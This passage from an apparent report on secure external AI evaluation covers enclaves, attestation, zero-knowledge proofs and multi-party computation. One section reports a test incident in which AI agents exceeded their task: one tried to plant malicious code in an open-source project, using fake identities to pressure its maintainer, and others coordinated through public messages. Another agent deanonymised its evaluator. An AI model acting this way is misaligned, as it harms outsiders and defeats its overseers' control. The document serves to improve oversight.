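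| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that changing a model's internals carries the most. Queries are rated "high", but an evaluator who tries to get past the safeguards of a model on sale adds little risk, because any customer can try the same. The risk is greater if the evaluator has an unreleased or less restricted version, or if its findings leak.

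The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative. They warn that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real examples do not necessarily involve evaluators. In one, reported in August 2025, thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to copy large volumes of its customers' data. The example closest to an audit is Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This leak is good evidence against handing out copies of weights, but much weaker evidence against letting evaluators read activations through an API.

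The taskforce's recommended safeguards follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people no more access than they need and assuming that an intruder will eventually get in. They fall into three groups:

- Technical measures, which are the developer's job. They include secure enclaves, systems that block the export of data, API access limited to the agreed test, hardware security keys, and passwords that expire automatically.
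- Procedures, most of them shared between the two sides. They include vetting and training the evaluator's staff, logging and reviewing sessions, and checking that access really ends when the test does.
- Contract terms, which are also shared. They include destroying data afterwards, reporting breaches, assessing the evaluator's security before it gets access, and legal protection for research in good faith.

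Most of these would place little burden on an evaluator, but two could defeat a secret test. Hurel and colleagues want the two sides to log and review evaluation sessions, and the developer to check the queries for suspicious patterns, so the developer would see the questions. The framework describes the developer's risks in detail but doesn't do the same for the evaluator's, perhaps because it covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A regulator that adopted it would need to change the logging rule, for instance by having someone other than the developer keep the logs, or by recording how much data leaves the system instead of the questions.

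### The evaluator's own security

The strongest recent evidence about evaluators' security comes from an accident that involved no theft. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. AISI had been running a hacking challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. It had given the AI agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' misuse classifiers.

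In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

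AISI had deliberately left the agents a way to reach the internet, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and AISI's general monitoring caught the traffic only afterwards. AISI was still unsure how far the agents understood that the people were real.

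The incident matters for the evaluator's secrets as well as for public safety. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A model with internet access can therefore leak a secret test by itself. It can also make the test's statistics unreliable, because runs are not independent when agents help one another.

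In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. The agent had also inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. When a developer hosts the model, whatever the agent reads passes through the developer's servers, so the evaluator has to keep secrets from the agent as well as from the company.

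AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The tighter internet controls should also reassure developers, since a thief taking data out of AISI would need a way through the network too. AISI described these changes as a first phase, with more work to come.

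The Australian Signals Directorate drew similar lessons in *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026). It advised organisations that test AI models' hacking skills to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to issue passwords that expire quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warned them not to rely only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. This warning matters most to evaluators with deep access, who often switch the safeguards off.

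### Searching training data without seeing it

A developer that won't hand over its training data may still let an evaluator search it. OpenMined and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI showed how this can work. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web pages. It mixed in material from AISI about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones.

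The search used PySyft, the OpenMined software that later ran the Google DeepMind trial, and went as follows:

1. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents.
2. It wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. It sent the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
4. EleutherAI's system ran the approved program on the real documents.
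5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, but not the documents.

The program ranked documents by a standard measure called TF-IDF. In its basic form, a document's score for a word is the number of times the word appears in that document, multiplied by log(N/d), where N is the number of documents in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more than common ones.

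The search for "subtilis" found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. The search for "RSV" found 60%, but about eight of every nine documents it returned were false alarms. The search for "influenza" found 57%, and about four of every five documents it returned were false alarms. These results are good enough to establish that a topic is present, which was the aim, but not that it is absent. A better search method would help, but a regulator searching a company's data still couldn't calculate these percentages, because EleutherAI could do so only by knowing which documents were relevant. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a search works on their own data first.

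The arrangement protected the developer's secret much better than the evaluator's. EleutherAI read the search program before running it, so a company in its place would learn exactly what the regulator was looking for. The company could also run the program on a cleaned-up copy of the data, or alter the results before releasing them. EleutherAI left it to future work to prove to an evaluator that the search ran as specified and on the promised data.

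## Running the test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave can supply the proof that EleutherAI's search lacked. It encrypts what it holds in memory and can produce an attestation, a signed report of exactly which software it is running. An evaluator that trusts the report can send secret questions to a machine it doesn't own, and a developer can send its weights to the same machine.

Anyone who rents a computer ordinarily has to trust its owner not to read the data on it, and not to run a different program and send back false results. Trask and colleagues call the first protection privacy and the second veracity. With an enclave, the owner would need help from the company that made the chip to violate either one.

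### How an enclave shows what it is running

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip can sign messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip from a program imitating one. All the later steps depend on the numbers staying secret. If they leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, a thief can sign false reports.

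The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory, so a technician who pulled out the disk would find scrambled data.

Encryption doesn't protect the data if the software inside the enclave leaks it. An operating system that accepts remote logins would let an administrator change the program after the customer had checked it. A program that nobody has read could copy the customer's data to another machine. Enclaves therefore run modified software that doesn't support a keyboard, screen or remote login and tightly limits outgoing messages. The customer needs to know that the enclave is running only this software.

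The chip and the software establish this by measuring each layer as it loads. To measure a layer is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The firmware measures the core of the operating system before handing over control, and so on up to the application. One common way to record the chain is to keep a running value. If L_1 to L_n are the layers, H is the hash function, r_0 is zero and ‖ means joining two strings end to end, then:

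r_i = H(r_(i−1) ‖ H(L_i))

The final value, r_n, depends on every layer and the order in which they load. Software that loads later can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value, so a tampered layer can't erase its own measurement. The chip signs the measurements together with a public key that the enclave created when it started. A customer who encrypts data with that key knows that only this enclave, running this software, can read it.

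A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what it should be, so the design calls for reproducible builds. The software's developers publish the source code, and anyone who compiles it gets a bit-for-bit identical file with the same fingerprint. Customers don't have to compile it themselves, because it takes only one honest person to compile the code and publish a mismatch to expose a substituted program.

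Before sending any data, each customer requests a report from the enclave that includes a random number the customer has just chosen, so that nobody can replay an old report. The customer then traces the report's signature back to the manufacturer and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. If any differ, the customer does not send the data.

Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's internal code or its security firmware, which are the lowest layers. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because customers already have to trust the manufacturer's signature. The firmware is also the same on every machine, so the owner of one machine can't prepare a special version for one victim. This is a good argument against the risk of a targeted attack, but it doesn't rule out a flaw that every chip shares.

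### Protecting two users from each other

The enclave described so far protects one customer from the machine's owner. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator and the developer are both customers on the same machine, and each needs protection from the other. An enclave alone doesn't provide this. If the program sends the evaluator's questions to the developer, the enclave will still run it as written and attest that it did.

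The solution is simple when both sides can read the program. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and check that the attestation matches it before sending their balances.

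In an AI evaluation, the programs may be secret too. The developer's inference code, which runs the questions through the weights, can reveal the architecture, and the evaluator's scoring code reveals what the evaluator is looking for. If both programs are kept secret, each side would have to approve one it can't read.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into small pieces. A model's inference code consists largely of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, which open-source libraries provide. Only the arrangement of these operations is secret. A developer can therefore black out the confidential passages, while a tool called syft-restrict confirms that they use only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can calculate with the test questions but can't transmit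 them. The evaluator can redact its own scoring code in the same way.

A ban on network access doesn't cover the test result, which has to leave the enclave. The evaluator's hidden code could copy the model's weights into the result, giving the evaluator the model without using the network. Trask and colleagues therefore want the evaluator's list to exclude operations that could leak the developer's property. A cap on the size of the result would also help. With a one-megabyte cap, copying a 16-gigabyte model would take 16,000 runs.

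The developer could use the result in a similar way. If it learns only how many of 1,000 questions its model passed, there are 1,001 possible scores, so the result carries about 10 bits of information, or roughly one letter of text. But if it receives the model's answers, its hidden code could write the questions into them, so the safest rule is to send the answers only to the evaluator.

With PySyft, which managed both of the trials below, a double-blind evaluation goes as follows:

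1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side requests the attestation and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side supplies a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
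5. Each side uploads its code, redacted where necessary, and its encrypted secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until it has both approvals.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they agreed on. It then shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

### A rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined first tried this across two organisations in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced AISI's confidential tests.

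Each organisation stored its stand-in secret and a mock version of it on its own servers. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip (GPU) and an AMD processor with a security feature called SEV-SNP. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's online services checked the attestations. A researcher wrote the test program using the mock versions and submitted it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Reviewers at both organisations read and signed all the code. The enclave then fetched the model and the data over an encrypted channel, ran the test, sent the results only to the researcher who had started it, and shut down.

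Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The other 96% was time people spent on their parts of the process, even though everyone involved was on the same call. A company with real secrets would presumably also want its lawyers and security staff to review the arrangement first. The participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it.

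In the rehearsal, two organisations agreed on a joint computation and carried it out. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, so the rehearsal didn't show that the method could protect a commercial model.

In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between the nonprofit OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on AI. They will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the questions have to stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. NIST intends the research to inform voluntary standards and advice. The announcement doesn't name any developer or model that CAISI will test this way.

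### The Gemini trials

Both sides risked real secrets for the first time in the summer of 2026. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described on its general release a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest in its family. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep the test questions secret. Without an enclave, the evaluators would therefore almost certainly have had to use Google's API.

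The enclave was a virtual machine in Google's cloud, with a single H100 GPU and an Intel processor whose TDX feature encrypts memory. It ran under Confidential Space, Google's system for this kind of work, in which MLCommons had already tested encrypted medical imaging models. PySyft handled the submissions and approvals, and Google's own software ran the model. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, where the model's software exchanged data with the other programs through a channel that works only within one machine.

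AVERI ran its evaluation first, with unreleased questions from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions before sending them into the enclave and decrypted the answers that came out, which its staff then judged. AILuminate usually relies on machines to judge answers, and MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* lists a shortage of machine evaluators as an obstacle to extending the benchmark to African languages. Human judges may notice subtleties that a program misses, but they can read far fewer answers.

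Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues give hardly any other details of this test. According to OpenMined, Google could not see the questions or answers in either trial, and neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

The partners published the method but no safety score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Without a score, outsiders can't tell how safe the model was or whether it did worse on the hidden questions than on published ones, which would suggest contamination. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

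### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial fell short of their design. Google's software for running Gemini includes its own versions of many operations, and rewriting it to use only open-source ones would have been too much work for a pilot. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code and that the allow-list didn't cover all of it. The allow-list was supposed to guarantee that hidden code couldn't send the questions out. For the code it didn't cover, AVERI had to rely on the enclave's other barriers and on Google's good faith.

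The operating system had a similar gap. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. However, each build uses private signing keys, so someone who compiles the same source gets a different file. AVERI could confirm that the machine was running the system Google had vouched for, but couldn't confirm by rebuilding it that this system matched the published source.

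Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the intended design, each side checks the chip manufacturer's signature itself, without relying on anyone else.

These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI was hiding its questions. An enclave is trustworthy if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against the customer. In this trial, Google built the model, owned the computer, supplied the operating system and vouched for the attestation. Isaac and colleagues claim more than the technical report can support when they write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The trial supports only a weaker claim, that Google could not have collected the questions by accident, as it might have through ordinary API logs, and that collecting them deliberately would have meant tampering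 with its own security system. That is already a large improvement for an evaluator that mainly fears accidental contamination, but it isn't enough for a regulator that suspects the developer of cheating.

Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would remove several of Google's roles. The 2024 rehearsal used Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft had no stake in either secret. With a real model, though, the developer would have to send the weights to a computer owned by another company, quite possibly a competitor.

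Model size is the other big obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 such GPUs, before counting the memory it uses while it runs. Data then has to travel between GPUs and between machines, and every connection needs encryption. Even encrypted traffic can leak information about a model, and in 2024 Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could do so. The Gemini team names encrypted clusters of many GPUs as its next milestone. Until somebody builds one, the method works for small commercial models but not for the largest ones, which worry regulators most.

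Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test a model's hacking skills. They suggest that if the model tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt. This would need an extra mechanism, because in the design they describe, the chip records the fingerprint when the software loads, and later changes in memory don't affect it. An enclave that strictly limits outgoing messages is also unsuitable for tests like AISI's, in which agents used the open internet.

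### Attestable Audits

Nothing in the seven steps shows that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a system that links the two. The auditor agrees the test with a regulator, so that somebody other than the auditor has checked it, and the developer never sees it. The system then works in three stages:

- **Preparation.** This stage is optional. The developer sends its encrypted model, M, to an enclave, which makes a smaller version, M_q, by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave publishes an attestation containing the hashes of both versions, as evidence that one came from the other.
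- **Audit.** The developer uploads M_q, and the auditor uploads its code and questions, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the enclave's records, and releases a single overall result, R. An attestation that ties R to the hashes of the model and the test goes into a public log.
- **Use.** The product also runs in an enclave, which looks up the audit in the log and shuts down if the hash of the loaded model doesn't match. When a customer sends a prompt, the reply comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model and R.

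A customer can later prove that a particular answer came from an audited model, and can show a regulator a bad answer that the audit should have prevented. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that has to prove in court which model was driving. This requires the developer to serve its customers from enclaves all the time, a much larger commitment than running a single test in an enclave.

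The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves have no GPUs, so the model ran on ordinary processors, which are much slower. Schnabl and colleagues also compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and repeated the test without an enclave and on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
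|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave made the model only about 10% slower. It more than doubled the price because it required a larger machine, only part of which could run the model. Doing without a GPU raised the price far more than the enclave did. Schnabl and colleagues conclude that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but according to their figures that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). With the enclave, the ratio is about 48.

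Even so, the absolute cost is small. Generating 3,000 answers of 256 tokens each for a regulator would cost about $45 in the enclave and less than $1 on the GPU. Time is a bigger problem, because the enclave would take almost five days and the GPU about an hour. Enclaves that include a GPU should close most of this gap. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Trask and colleagues give no measurement from the Gemini trials, but they cite NVIDIA measurements of less than 5% on the H100.

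The attestation proves that the compressed model, M_q, came from the full model, M, but not that a test of M_q is a good test of M. The full model answered 58.9% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 51.4% for the compressed model in the enclave, although the two also differed in how much text they could take in at once. Toxicity hardly changed. A regulator could probably use the compressed model to test how often the full model is abusive. If the regulator wanted to know whether the full model could help build a weapon, however, the compressed model might fail at tasks that the full model can do.

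### When the hardware fails

Both designs depend on the chip protecting its secrets, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around that protection. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on enclaves from 2021, 2024 and 2025, the last of which, BadRAM, undermined the protection of memory. In October 2025 university researchers published another, TEE.fail, which used physical access to a server to extract secret keys from machines with current Intel and AMD enclaves. The Intel keys included some used to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a genuine enclave. The attack worked against TDX, the Intel feature that the Gemini trials relied on the following year.

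Both papers overstate how well enclaves resist physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues say that memory encryption keeps physical attackers from reading data in use, and Trask and colleagues make a similar claim about a cloud company that inspects its own machines. But Intel and AMD do not intend their enclaves to stop attacks that require special equipment attached to the memory.

Whoever houses the machine has physical access to it, so these attacks are most worrying when the developer or the evaluator is the host. A developer that hosts the enclave could try to extract the questions or forge the attestation, and an evaluator that hosts it could try to extract the weights. If no neutral host is available, there is a case for letting the developer host it, because nobody can recall leaked weights, while an evaluator can replace leaked questions with some work. The evaluator should then assume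 that a determined developer could read its questions, and should not send any whose leak would be dangerous in itself.

When a manufacturer fixes a flaw with new firmware, customers can refuse to use chips that still run the old version, because the attestation shows which version a chip has. This protects later tests, but it can't recover secrets already taken, and new firmware may not be able to fix a weakness in the physical design.

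Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. They point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of k kinds of enclave has an independent chance q of being broken. An attacker must break every kind to fake all the results, which has probability q^k, but only one to steal the questions or the weights, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is 5%, using three kinds instead of one lowers the risk of all the results being faked from 5% to about 0.01%, but raises the risk of theft from 5% to about 14%. An auditor with public questions and a public model should use as many kinds as it can afford. In a double-blind test, where both sides have secrets, one well-chosen kind may be better.

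Enclaves are one of several methods under study. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could check AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. Besides enclaves, they considered repeating a developer's computations, attaching sensors to the hardware, and using zero-knowledge proofs, which don't depend on a chip manufacturer's honesty.

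Governments that distrust each other may also suspect each other of having tampered with the chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and verified, where they could run computations on each other's secrets. They also propose simple verification devices in ordinary data centres. They judge that states could not yet verify each other's compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

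## Proving a result with cryptography instead of trusted hardware

An enclave is only as trustworthy as its chip. Cryptography can provide some of the same assurance without special hardware. The simplest tool is a commitment, a published fingerprint that ties its publisher to one version of a file without revealing the file.

### Commitments

Suppose a developer and a regulator agree in May to hold a test in June. The developer publishes a hash of its model weights, and the regulator publishes a hash of its test set. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash under a modern hash function, so hashing a file again later would reveal a swap. If the developer fails and complains that the regulator made the questions harder after seeing the model, the regulator can give the test set to an appeal board, which hashes it and compares the result with the hash from May. If the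 regulator suspects that the developer tested a tamer model, an inspector can check the weights in the same way.

A plain hash hides a file only if the file is hard to guess. Suppose the regulator commits to an answer key of 20 yes-or-no answers. There are 2^20 possible keys, about a million, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds and see which one matches. Nobody could guess a new model's weights like this, but a rival who suspects that the "new" model is really a public one can hash the public one and compare. The remedy is to hash the file together with a long random value, r:

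commitment = H(r ‖ file)

The owner keeps r secret until it opens the commitment. If r has 256 bits, an attacker who has guessed the right answer key still has to try up to 2^256 values of r to confirm it.

If the regulator publishes a single hash of the whole test set, it has to reveal every question to settle a dispute over one. A Merkle tree avoids this. The regulator hashes each question with a different random value, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it publishes. To show that a question was in a set of 1,024, it reveals that question, its random value and ten hashes from the tree, while the other 1,023 questions stay secret.

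A commitment alone doesn't prove which model answered the test. A developer could commit to one model and send back answers from another, and only someone with the weights could detect the switch. A zero-knowledge proof lets the regulator verify that the answers came from the committed model without having access to its weights.

### How a developer proves an answer

Let w be the weights, x a question and y the answer. The developer wants to prove that it knows weights w which match its commitment and for which C(x, w) = y, where C is the model written out as arithmetic. It does so as follows:

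1. The developer rewrites the model as additions, multiplications and table look-ups on whole numbers, and publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The evaluator sends a question.
3. The developer runs the model and records every intermediate value.
4. It encodes this record as polynomials and commits to them. If the run was correct, the polynomials satisfy a known set of equations at every point. If any step was wrong, at least one equation fails almost everywhere.
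5. It hashes the commitments to get random points at which to check the equations. It can't choose the points, because changing the record changes the hash.
6. It sends the answer and the proof, which contains the values at those points, disguised with random numbers so that they don't give away the weights.
7. The evaluator checks the values against the equations and the commitments.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the developer has cheated and the check uses a random point from N possibilities, the check misses the cheating with probability at most d/N. With a degree of one million and two billion possible points, that limit is 1 in 2,000, and a developer could keep trying until the cheating went undetected. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, therefore draws points from about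 2^124 possibilities, which reduces the chance in this example to less than 1 in 10^31.

The evaluator learns that the committed model gave this answer to this question. It doesn't learn the weights, though in most designs it has to know the architecture. But the developer sees the question in step 2, because "zero-knowledge" refers only to what the person checking the proof learns. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, say that proofs keep the inputs confidential. Proofs can hide a bank's customer data from an auditor, but they don't hide the auditor's questions from the bank.

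Proofs can still support a valid test if the developer commits to its weights before seeing the questions, because it then can't train the tested model on them. But the regulator has to write new questions for the next model, since the developer has now seen the old ones.

### Early audits of small models

With EleutherAI's search of training data, a company could search a cleaned-up copy instead of the data it trained on. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system, ZkAudit, that prevents this for small models. The developer commits to its training data and model weights and proves every step of the training, which shows that the weights came from that data. An outsider can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data and weights, and the developer supplies it along with a proof that it is correct.

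ZkAudit worked on a small recommender system and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier whose standard version has about 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on arithmetic precision, and checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. Rounding to whole numbers reduced the classifiers' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

Audits of the finished models were cheaper. Comparing 1,020 training photographs with a copyright holder's picture cost $108. Another audit checked whether the recommender was burying a particular film, by comparing the film's score with those of randomly chosen ones. To estimate a share to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to take this many samples:

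n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ at 10%, an audit needs 600 samples for a margin of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for a margin of 1 point. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used these sample sizes, and the audits cost $0.42 and $10.59. An audit of how the recommender would have behaved with different training inputs cost $8,456, because the developer had to train the model twice and prove both runs.

Scaramuzza and colleagues built software to make such audits routine. In their main example, a bank proves to an auditor that its approved credit model produced a score from approved data. On a desktop computer, proving one output of a model with 110 weights took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as running the model. Proving took 7.8 seconds for both an image classifier with 3.5 million weights and one with 415,000, because the software padded both calculations to the same size. It is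 therefore hard to predict from these timings how proving time would grow for larger models.

Like a single test in an enclave, such a proof doesn't show which model the bank's customers get. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest checking this with enclaves or signed logs of which model the bank loads.

### Proofs for large language models

Two years ago, proofs for language models covered about 13 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion weights that uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. This may not be the largest model with a provable version, because *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) described one for a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's largest models are bigger than Maverick.

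The table compares FlashProve with three other systems. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), those for zkLLMPoT from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), and the rest from Solberg.

| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | 388 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes |
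| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

A Sable proof costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and an observer could work out all of them after about 19,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, for instance when a customer wants to check that a hosting company is running the model it advertises. A developer with secret weights needs something like FlashProve.

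By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. At the speed in the table, one H100 could prove the answers to 3,000 such questions of up to 1,024 tokens each in less than eight hours. For longer answers, FlashProve can check every token, but the rule it uses is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice.

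Both systems prove results from a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds, so its result can depend on the order of the steps. A machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it adds from left to right, but as 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Graphics chips change the order from run to run. The whole-number versions don't always agree with the originals. FlashProve's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, and Sable's differed at 13.7%. But on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Solberg's whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An average score probably carries over between versions, but a rare dangerous answer may not.

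A developer could remove this doubt by selling the whole-number version. Solberg's whole-number version ran as fast as a common compressed version when serving one user, and at 79% of its speed when serving 32. The regulator could then check the product as well as the test. Each day the developer would commit to a log of its answers, and the regulator would pick some at random for the developer to prove. If a proof takes 70 times as much work as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds 7% to the developer's computing bill. If the developer used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it.

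*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a model normally takes to read the same text. Song also objects that providers don't serve the whole-number version. Song's alternative leaves the product unchanged and checks random pieces of the computation, allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. By default, Song runs 315 checks and sets the limit for σ at one half, so a provider with slightly less than half of its computation wrong would still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks and makes the proof 6.6 times as much work.

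Song reasons that even the loose limit catches providers who want to save money, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the computation wrong. But a developer that wants to pass a safety test could run the right model in full, change the first word of a few dangerous answers from "Sure" to "Sorry", and let the model complete the refusal. Song's guarantee explicitly excludes such small changes, so a regulator running a safety test needs a full proof.

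### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its secret into random-looking shares and gives one to the other side, and their computers work on the shares. Suppose they calculate modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The evaluator splits its secret number, 7, into 40 and 64, which add up to 104 and so leave a remainder of 7. The developer splits its number, 3, into 90 and 10. One computer holds 40 and 90, and the other holds 64 and 10. To add the secrets, each computer adds its own shares, which gives 33 and 74. These add up to 107, which leaves 10, the correct sum. The share each side receives doesn't reveal the other side's number.

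Multiplication is harder because two of the four terms in the product (40 + 64) × (90 + 10) combine shares that different computers hold. The computers have to exchange disguised messages to calculate those terms, 40 × 10 and 64 × 90. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, so communication accounts for much of the overhead, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes.

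Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system that took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. At that speed, 3,000 answers of 256 tokens would take 196 days. Many of the faster methods also assume that everyone follows the protocol, but a developer under audit may have reasons not to. Protecting against cheating is far more expensive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that with such protection, training even an eight-layer image classifier could require 5 petabytes of traffic, for which a cloud company would charge $450,000.

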